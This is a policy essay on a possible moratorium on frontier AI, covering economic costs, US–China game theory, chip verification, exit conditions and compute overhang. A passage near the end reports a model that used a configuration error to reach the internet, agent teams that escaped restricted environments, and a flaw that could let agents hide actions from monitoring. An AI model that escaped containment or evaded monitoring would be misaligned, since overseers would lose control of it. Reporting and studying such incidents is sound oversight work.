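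How much people would lose from a pause also depends on what it forbids. If it stops only the building of more powerful models, people can keep using the ones they have, and 80,000 Hours argues that those alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports outside auditors but also wants to spread AI's benefits faster across countries and companies, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Much of that spread could continue while frontier development is halted. People would lose far more under a law like the Sanders–Casar bill if its list of forbidden abilities took current models away from hospitals and laboratories.

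Another drawback of a ban on making more AI chips is the damage it could do to chip companies. One reader of Karnofsky's essay warned that a halt to hardware lasting more than ten years would in effect dismantle companies like Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the most advanced chips. Another replied that the damage would depend on the details, because if governments also required chips with built-in monitoring, the existing companies could develop them and might keep their lead.

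A slower start might also bring the benefits of AI sooner. Rao (2026) claims in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slow AI is smooth AI and smooth AI is fast AI. There is some precedent for an accident delaying a technology more than caution would have. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, and the last ones shut in 2023. But this precedent supports a pause only if the pause makes a disaster less likely.

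### Would safety research survive?

AI companies fund a lot of safety research and provide the models it uses. If a pause drove investors away or cut the companies' income, the companies might shrink their safety teams, which would weaken the research the pause was meant to help. This risk grows with the length of the pause.

How much a moratorium advances safety research depends largely on how it ends. If it ends on a fixed date, companies can wait it out, and spending more on safety won't let them resume earlier. If it ends when developers can show that their next models are safe, they have a strong reason to fund safety research. Governments could also pay for the research directly, though they would need to hire people who now work for the companies.

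Keeping the research relevant would be harder. Some safety researchers at the leading companies think they need access to frontier technology because they fear missing a change in how developers build models. During a long pause, researchers might solve the problems of today's systems, only for developers to resume with a different design. Better monitoring and security would probably still be useful then, but findings about particular models might not apply. That is a reason to end a pause in small steps and test after each one.

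### Objections to weak pauses

Many objections to a pause apply only if it is short, national or voluntary. The best known is that under a voluntary pause, the companies most worried about risk stop first and lose customers, investors and researchers to those least worried. 80,000 Hours argues that even when companies all agree a slowdown would be safer, none of them wants to be the first to slow down. A law that binds every company in a country removes this problem there but leaves foreign rivals free to continue.

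Karnofsky's position depends on this distinction. If everyone shared his view of the risks, he would want a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on improving general AI capabilities. The pause would also cover production of the most useful chips and any new algorithms that could contribute much to those capabilities. It would end when people knew how to take another step with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume after that step. This view was not convenient for him, since he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

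But he feared that campaigning for such a pause would produce a partial one. Researchers might move from countries that paused to countries that didn't. A government might ban large training runs but let companies stockpile chips and improve their methods, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. Rules with many loopholes might depend on honesty, in which case the people most concerned about the danger would drop out of AI development. He found it much harder to say whether partial pauses like these would do any good.

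He gave two examples, both with low confidence. He would probably welcome an American law that banned training runs beyond the scale of the strongest existing models, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risk. He would welcome it even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined, because it would show the world that the United States took the danger seriously. He would oppose a pause made by executive order if the next president was likely to cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and it had no effect on chips or algorithms.

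By that standard, Sanders and Casar were right to ask for a statute that imposes a pause with no fixed end date. Their threshold of 10²⁵ operations is stricter than the one Karnofsky had in mind, because it is well below the scale of today's largest models. His example also required broad support for the ban itself, and a poll in which most Americans say AI is developing too fast doesn't establish that. An executive order would be quicker to obtain than an act of Congress, but on Karnofsky's reasoning it could be worse than no pause if it lasted only until the next election.

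## Could a moratorium hold between rival companies and countries?

Two rivals may be better off if both stop, but each would do best by continuing after the other stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American AI companies. Altman had just said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

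A company can survive a short pause, but a long one is riskier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each led at different times, and each releases a stronger model every few months, so a company that paused alone would probably lose its place within months. A national law could bind all three, but no authority can bind the United States and China, so a pause between them would last only as long as both preferred to keep it.

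### How long could the United States pause alone?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months to that figure because Epoch counts from public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. In April, Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the gap was "several months or more" and that a shortage of compute was holding Chinese developers back.

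An American pause could therefore last seven to nine months before China drew level. But that assumes Chinese developers would keep up their present speed with nobody ahead of them. At the moment they train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data cheaply once it is no longer new, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of it.

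If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would gradually run out of things to copy. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. A follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × gap

The second part is diffusion, meaning whatever the follower picks up from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion shrinks with it, until only the follower's own research is left. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, a lead of *L* months lasts for

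L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The table applies this to a seven-month lead.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | How long the lead lasts after a halt |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| Half | About 10 months |
| Four-fifths | About 14 months |

These figures assume that the speed of the follower's own research stays constant. Growing compute and help from AI models would shorten them. In Gan's fuller simulation, a six-month lead lasts 12 months, but he took the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project. He used it to infer that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, and he has no direct measurement of that share.

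Chinese developers may also be getting a smaller share of their progress from distilling American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should widen, but each month of a pause would then use up closer to a full month of it. The lead may also be shorter where it matters most. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest in agentic coding, which is also the most useful skill for automating AI research.

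On these numbers, a six-month American pause looks fairly safe, but a year-long one looks like a gamble. A slowdown would give up less of the lead than a halt. IFP's 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, or about 13 months of lead, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by only about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China, which supports limits on compute more than a long moratorium.

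What the paused companies do with their chips also matters. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that a law could make them use all their compute to serve outside customers. This rule is simple to enforce, but it leaves no compute for safety research. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 71% if the leader pauses for a year and gives all its compute to customers, and 29% if the leader moves its research compute into safety instead. The scenario is very pessimistic, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages themselves.

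### Gan's model of an agreement

A longer pause needs both countries. In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Gan examines when two rivals would voluntarily maintain one. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of it.

Gan assumes that each country can pause or advance, and scores each outcome by combining the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of developing it.

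| Outcome for one country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances while the other keeps pausing | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

To get the second score, Gan values survival at 1 and full control at 4, and splits control equally between the two countries, so each gets 1 + 2 = 3 if there is no catastrophe. A mutual pause has a 10% chance of catastrophe and a penalty of 0.2, so each country scores 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A race has a 40% chance of catastrophe and a penalty of 0.8, so each scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Each country therefore scores 1.5 more in a mutual pause than in a race, but could do even better by cheating.

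Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If the other side discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. At that level, though, a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it 68% of the time. A government that wanted to be confident of discovering a breakout in time, and not just to remove its rival's incentive to cheat, would need much more monitoring.

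Inspectors who have a year to reach that 32% can work at half the intensity of inspectors who have six months. Gan assumes that cost rises in proportion to intensity and that neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. At the cost he assumes, the most intensive monitoring that both countries would fund takes 6.89 months to reach 32%, so the agreement holds only while a country has at least that long to discover a breakout and respond.

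That response time shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to use. It would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. The time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries.

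Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Responding to a breakout takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
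| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never starts |

The 18.9-month figure depends on values for survival and control that Gan says no evidence guides, so it is not a forecast. He also treats the follower overtaking the frozen frontier as decisive, but in his own simulation a leader that did not respond to the breakout and restarted on schedule would still reach the final milestone first.

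A more serious problem is that the game uses much milder risks than the simulation behind it, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable. With the simulation's risks, the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

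The finding that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate is more robust than the date. That is a problem for a plan like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, unless monitoring becomes much cheaper or the agreement also limits chips.

Negotiators could also set a lower limit on AI development, so that a violator would need longer to reach dangerous capabilities. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit low enough that others would catch any violator well before it reached them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same idea, capping Iran's stock of enriched uranium well below the amount needed for a bomb.

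### Checking that a rival has stopped

A moratorium would depend on verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have all introduced self-reporting requirements for companies, but says that these do not replace outside oversight. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what data centres are doing with them and whether anyone is continuing banned research.

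*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start locating AI chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. The obstacle is getting countries to let them in. A chip could instead prove its location remotely by measuring how quickly it exchanges signals with servers around the world. That requires new chips or an added processor, and enough protection to stop the owner from extracting the secret key that identifies the chip.

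New chips are easier to track than old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. This is feasible because TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

Chips already in private hands are harder to monitor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks that American officials could introduce quickly, but most of them rely to some degree on documents from the exporter or owner, who could falsify them. Using several checks together makes cheating more expensive but not impossible. That may be enough against smugglers, but a government hiding its own chips could afford the expense.

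A data centre could log its chips' work so that inspectors can verify it. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to test the log, then check that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for the reruns, and the United States and China have no such shared facility.

Another method limits the connections between chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a user's question requires much less data to pass in and out of a group of chips. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with everything else. Scher and Thiergart thought this needed only small changes to existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less optimistic. Chips with these limits built in still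 don't exist, and start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, but the method is improving.

Tools that would stop a violation are less developed than tools that would reveal one. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that proposals for enforcing rules on the chip remain mostly policy ideas, with little that an engineer could build. Some gaps are commercial and could close sooner. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that cloud companies' secure hardware can already attest to what it is running, but developers don't offer this attestation to their users.

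*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a crude fallback for verifying a pause, in which states switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Governments could do this with present technology, but they would lose existing AI services as well as new models, which would make the pause far more expensive to maintain.

**Monitoring research** is probably the hardest of the three. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or their equivalent, for about half of the new methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement from Scher's institute would let anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

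But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so a researcher eventually needs a big cluster, where inspectors could check the training code for unfamiliar methods. Also, perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the right skills.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. The ones he considers easiest to introduce are old: rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary spying and signed statements from several employees at once. Some precedents are strong. The American securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and the nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other precedents are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, but no country has ever requested one.

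Most of these methods work because secret projects employ people, who talk, resign or defect. If AI models come to do most of the research, a secret project will need little besides chips. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for this reason. A ban on research would therefore be easier to verify now, while developers still need human researchers, than after they have automated the work.

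### The hardwired pause

In early October, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building the pause into the chips, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, wrote the newspaper article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. They claim that such a pause could last "a decade or more".

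Factories would stop making chips that can train models and switch to inference-only chips, which run finished models but lack operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also restrict the new chips to models that had passed a safety check. Governments would register and monitor the existing chips, then retire them as replacements arrived. People could keep using AI throughout, so the pause would be much less disruptive than switching everything off.

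The plan addresses the weakness in Gan's example, where the time available to respond to a cheat shrinks because research compute keeps growing. If the world stopped making training chips and retired the old ones, a cheat would have less compute each year, and the time available to respond could stop shrinking or even grow.

The main argument that a moratorium could hold is that cheating would have to happen on a huge scale. William Fithian, a statistician, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Advancing the frontier would take more than that, and whoever cheated would have to pretend the whole time that the chips were being used for something else.

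That argument is strong for the first few years and much weaker by the tenth. The article concedes that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years, 400 after five and two after ten. The requirement would stay above 1,000 chips for a decade only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.6-fold a year.

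A pause would slow these gains because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. If governments also outlawed the research, Scher guesses that effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. So ten years is conceivable, but probably not with chip controls alone. The pause would also need limits on research, which inspectors are worst equipped to check.

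The census of existing chips would also have to be extremely thorough. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith cites an IFP estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in 2026. If inspectors missed 1% of one year's output, they would fail to account for about 69,000 chips, nearly as many as trained Astra. Fithian argues that chips are expensive and leave a long trail of sales and tax records. Those records should expose most private owners, but a government could keep its own chips out of them.

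Secret production is less of a worry. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier chips, because the plant would be too large and complex. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which argues for a shutdown, estimates that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain. But China already makes AI chips, with Huawei producing the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s this year by Feith's figures. That is tiny compared with American output, but if China openly left the agreement, it would be enough for roughly one Astra-sized cluster a year.

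The replacement chips are at an early stage. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a card from the start-up Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently etched into it. The company claims the card runs 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, though no independent tester had confirmed this. The model has only 8 billion parameters, and it's unclear whether the approach would work at a reasonable price for a model the size of Astra. Chips that merely lack the operations needed for training would be more flexible, but someone would have to show that engineers couldn't work around the restriction.

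Inference-only chips would also allow some AI research to continue. A model running on them could still work on new training methods and write the code for them, even if nobody could use the results until the pause ended. *Beyond Training* warns that developers can increasingly use more computation when running a model instead of training it further, so approved models might also become more capable during the pause.

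A hardwired pause of several years therefore looks technically plausible if the United States and China both want one. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the researchers had studied only a plan in which each country wants to pause as long as it can be confident that the other has, and that political willingness might be the hardest part. Fithian added that the verification tools were still in development.

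### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in September 2026 brought no agreement to slow AI. After the hardwired proposal came out in October, Nautilus reported that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

Suspicion about American motives is another obstacle. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called in June for developers to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. This is one university's commentary, not Beijing's position, but a Chinese official could reasonably point out that a pause that preserves the gap between the two countries would keep China in second place.

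Gan's model gives that objection some support. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. This complicates the popular American strategy of extending the country's lead over China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend doing so to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations, while also funding verification technology and keeping diplomacy open. A longer lead gives the United States more time to respond to a breakout, but the more certain it looks to win a race, the less it can plausibly offer China in return for agreeing not to race.

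Others doubt that the leverage exists. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that the AI race is driven by capital, fear and expertise spread around the world, so no single regulator can control it. It cites the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order forcing Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and said that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the concern. The paper recommends that governments control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development.

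The June episode is good evidence that suspending one company's models doesn't remove an ability that its rivals already have. It is weaker evidence against a limit on the next generation of models, because nobody has built them yet and doing so requires chips that very few factories can make. The institute's point about expertise will become stronger if training keeps getting cheaper.

Nuclear arms control also relied on each side being able to respond to cheating before the other gained a lasting advantage. In a pause, the equivalent is the threat to resume development, which the people most in favour of a pause have the most trouble making credible. A government that believed a race would probably end in catastrophe would have little reason to restart one because its rival had cheated.

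Each side could punish the other for breaking a moratorium by restricting supplies, which would be less self-destructive than racing. The United States and its allies could withhold chips and the machines that make them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which the chip industry also needs, and could withhold those. But neither side could do much to stop the other from withdrawing, as the United States did from the Iran agreement in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to its limits.

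## What happens after a moratorium is won?

A moratorium should include an exit condition, meaning what must be true before the pause ends. Governments are more likely to agree to a halt if they know what would end it. The exit condition also affects what the moratorium must cover from the first day. Chips and research ideas start accumulating as soon as training stops, so a limit on them added in the fourth year would be too late.

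Some people who want a halt would decide later what follows it. They argue that people put out a house fire before deciding whether to keep living in the house. They expect the public to understand AI better after a halt, and they want everyone to have a say in what comes next. This is a good reason not to wait for a complete plan, but a weaker reason to leave an exit clause out of the text, because a later legislature can still end a law without one by repealing it. A treaty without an exit clause has the opposite problem. Under international law, a country generally can't withdraw from such a treaty on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, so governments may refuse to sign.

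### What an agreement is for, and who ends it

Existing treaties offer little to copy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has succeeded. Most set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. The usual clause in arms control lets a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea used another to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise that withdrawal.

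Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits the compute used to train a model. He expects the parties to raise the limit in steps. He points out that they would have to agree on both the limit and their reason for it, because each reason implies a different way of ending the limit.

| Aim of the agreement | Evidence that could justify relaxing it | Main weakness |
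|---|---|---|
| Keep control of AI | Experts agree that alignment works, or can explain a capable model's outputs completely | Nobody has turned either idea into a precise test |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | Paid testers fail to get harmful answers from a capable model | Real attackers have more time and more ideas |
| Prepare for mass unemployment and other disruption | Each country submits a plan | A plan on paper may not work |
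| End the race between developers | One monitored global project replaces the competing ones | Any country whose membership is required can block the exit |

The misuse test has already produced a misleading result once, on a small scale. Finke cites *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had treated the first result as meeting their exit condition would have relaxed the agreement too early.

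Finke judges each possible exit condition by whether it tracks the real risk, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves each country, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. He gives most weight to tracking the risk, but the conditions that do this best are usually the hardest to check.

He recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new international organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to cover loss of control, misuse and harm to society. The countries would then vote on the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

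Five years of research under the limits should produce better conditions than negotiators could write today. But the plan makes it easy for a government that wants the limits gone to end the agreement too early, by rejecting every proposal for five years and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of countries could decide instead, which would remove the single veto but might make the other countries less willing to join. If the limits stayed until everyone agreed to lift them, one government could prolong the pause forever.

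The same problem of who decides arises inside a single company. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the repairs, three weeks later.

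OpenAI learned from the pause and made real repairs, but it decided for itself when they were good enough. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A law could require independent verification before training restarts.

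### Ending too early, or never

People who want a pause have proposed four main exit conditions, and each could end the pause too early or keep it going indefinitely.

| Exit condition | How the pause could end too early | How it could last forever |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The date arrives before the research is finished | Governments keep renewing it |
| A working regulator | The regulator opens without knowing how to recognise a dangerous model | Politicians never staff it, or it never approves anything |
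| Proof of safety | The proof leaves out something important | Nobody can produce a proof |
| Scientific and public consent | Experts or voters change their minds under commercial pressure | They never agree |

A fixed end date is easy to check, and many treaties have one. Finke rates it poorly as a measure of risk. Developers who expect the pause to expire can spend it preparing for the restart, and everyone with a stake in the outcome knows when to lobby. Short pauses can also become permanent. Germany's nuclear closures after Fukushima began as a three-month suspension of a plan to keep the plants running longer.

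**A working regulator** is the Sanders–Casar bill's condition for ending the pause. Officials can check whether an agency has staff and rules, but an agency can have both and still be unable to tell which models are safe. Opponents of AI could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the agency or confirm its leaders. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from American civil servants, had too few members to decide cases, even though the law that created it was still in force.

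**Proof of safety** sounds like the most demanding condition and may be impossible to meet. Finke describes one research agenda for extracting the algorithms inside a model and proving mathematically that they satisfy stated safety requirements. Many people in AI development consider this unachievable. A proof would also cover only the written requirements. If those omitted a way of manipulating people, for example, a model could pass and still manipulate people that way.

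**Scientific and public consent**, the condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, doesn't need a mathematical breakthrough, but somebody has to decide what question to ask the experts. Finke considers asking a council whether ending the agreement would raise the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years. Governments might reject its answer because they were more or less cautious than the council, or because they worried more about unemployment than extinction. Public consent is no easier to define, because a referendum, a vote in parliament and an opinion poll could give different results.

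In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, considers the danger of pausing for too long. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that concern about AI could grow until all AI development became taboo. People would then lose AI's benefits and might face other disasters that it could have helped them avoid. PauseAI proposes stating in advance when development should resume and restricting only the largest general models. It would also allow some training runs if developers could show that they were safe.

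The allowance for approved runs is the best part of this answer, since it gives researchers a way to show progress during the pause. The rest is less convincing. PauseAI says in one place that development should resume when there is broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely, and in another that it should resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Such a consensus could form in ten years, but provably safe AI might never be possible. PauseAI's limits also cover any model expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Many ordinary products now are, so the pause would no longer be confined to a few unusual models.

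Lifting the moratorium in small steps, with tests after each one, reduces both dangers. Regulators could tighten the limit again if they found something alarming. They would need much less certainty for each step than for lifting the moratorium all at once, and people who doubted that the pause would ever end could see the limit being relaxed.

### Compute overhang

Steps matter even more because of compute overhang, the unused chips and methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a pause stops large training runs for two years but leaves everything else alone. Assume that the compute a developer could use for one run grows 2.5-fold a year, and that better methods make each operation three times as useful every year, which was Epoch AI's estimate in 2024. The size of the jump is

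(2.5 × 3)² = 56.25

A developer's first run after the pause could therefore use about 56 times the effective compute of its last run before the pause. Compute accounts for a factor of 6.25 and methods for a factor of 9.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain from methods at about 3.5-fold a year, which would raise the jump to 77-fold. If compute instead doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in his models, the jump would be 144-fold. The 2.5-fold figure is on the low side, since the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year in 2024. But part of that growth came from longer runs, and companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them.

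Effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year in 2024, so at that rate a 56-fold increase would have taken about 19 months without a pause. A two-year halt to training would therefore set developers back only about five months, plus the time needed for the new run. Limits on chips and research would preserve much more of the delay.

| What stops for two years | Possible jump | Ordinary progress that arrives at once | Delay that remains |
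|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 56-fold | 19 months | 5 months |
| Training runs and growth in usable compute | 9-fold | 10 months | 14 months |
| Training runs and research on methods | 6-fold | 8 months | 16 months |
| Training and compute growth, with research at half speed | 3-fold | 5 months | 19 months |
| All three | None | None | 24 months |

A halt to chip production would also slow the restart, because new factories and data centres take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip plant takes about two years, and that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will take four or five.

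Research is harder to slow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow it dramatically, because many past innovations needed little compute. Caps 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025 might slow it more. A ban only on training could even speed research up, since developers could use the chips meant for training the next model to run experiments instead.

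It is unclear whether developers would make such a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched for past cases in which a technology stopped improving and then advanced rapidly once the obstacle disappeared, but found no convincing ones. Land speed records and the American navy between the world wars partly fit. One plausible reason for the lack of clear cases is that people put little effort into a technology while they can't develop it. AI may be different, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models for customers.

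*Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a developer would make up some, but not all, of the progress lost during a pause. How much it makes up depends partly on hardware, and estimates of hardware progress differ widely. PauseAI quotes a figure of 2.5 years for computing power per dollar to double, which comes to about 2.3-fold growth over three years. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* expected 64-fold growth over the same period, assuming three new generations of chip, each four times better than the last. The slower figure comes from a long historical record and is more believable as an estimate of computing power per dollar. But it leaves out the extra chips that companies would buy, which account for most of the growth in compute.

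A bigger jump in capability after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of using a model of a given ability, which grows with time, from the danger of building a more capable one. In his example, a one-year pause near the time AI starts to take over AI research lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing from it. Developers wait with a fairly safe model, then use their extra compute to pass quickly through the more dangerous levels.

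That assumes each improvement is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, which many supporters of a pause would reject. Developers who move faster have less time to test each model and notice problems. If the danger rises more than in proportion to speed, as Gan allows, catching up could cancel the benefit or make things worse.

The extra compute could also allow a slower restart. In Gan's example, where compute quadruples each year, a developer that stops for a year can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its chips on capabilities research instead of half. It reaches every later stage exactly a year late and can use the spare chips for other work. If it also spends the pause on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. A similar pause followed by capabilities research at the original share leaves the chance at 20%, though that pause starts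 six weeks later, which may explain part of the difference. As with Gan's other simulation, the comparison is more useful than the percentages, and it supports limiting how much compute developers may use when they restart.

Those limits could last a long time. Suppose governments freeze the cap on training runs for five years while usable compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Developers would then have about 98 times as much compute as the cap allowed. If governments then doubled the cap every six months, it would take nearly ten more years to catch up with the growing supply of chips, or a little over three if that supply stopped growing when the doubling began. A cautious exit is therefore much more practical if the pause also covers chips.

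The overhang would be most dangerous if a deal collapsed, because nobody would then enforce any steps. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a remedy from the AI Futures Project. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres built after it was made. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's chips, or both could build their data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. This would remove much of the hardware overhang but not the ideas. It would also require each government to accept that its rival could destroy an enormous investment.

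### How three earlier moratoria ended

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty, inspections or agreed terms for ending the pause. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it still did not test. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

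Testing then went well beyond its old pace. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests before the end of 1961, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. This resembles an overhang, because weapon designers had kept working and had nearly three years of ideas to try. The moratorium hadn't restricted weapons production either, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961.

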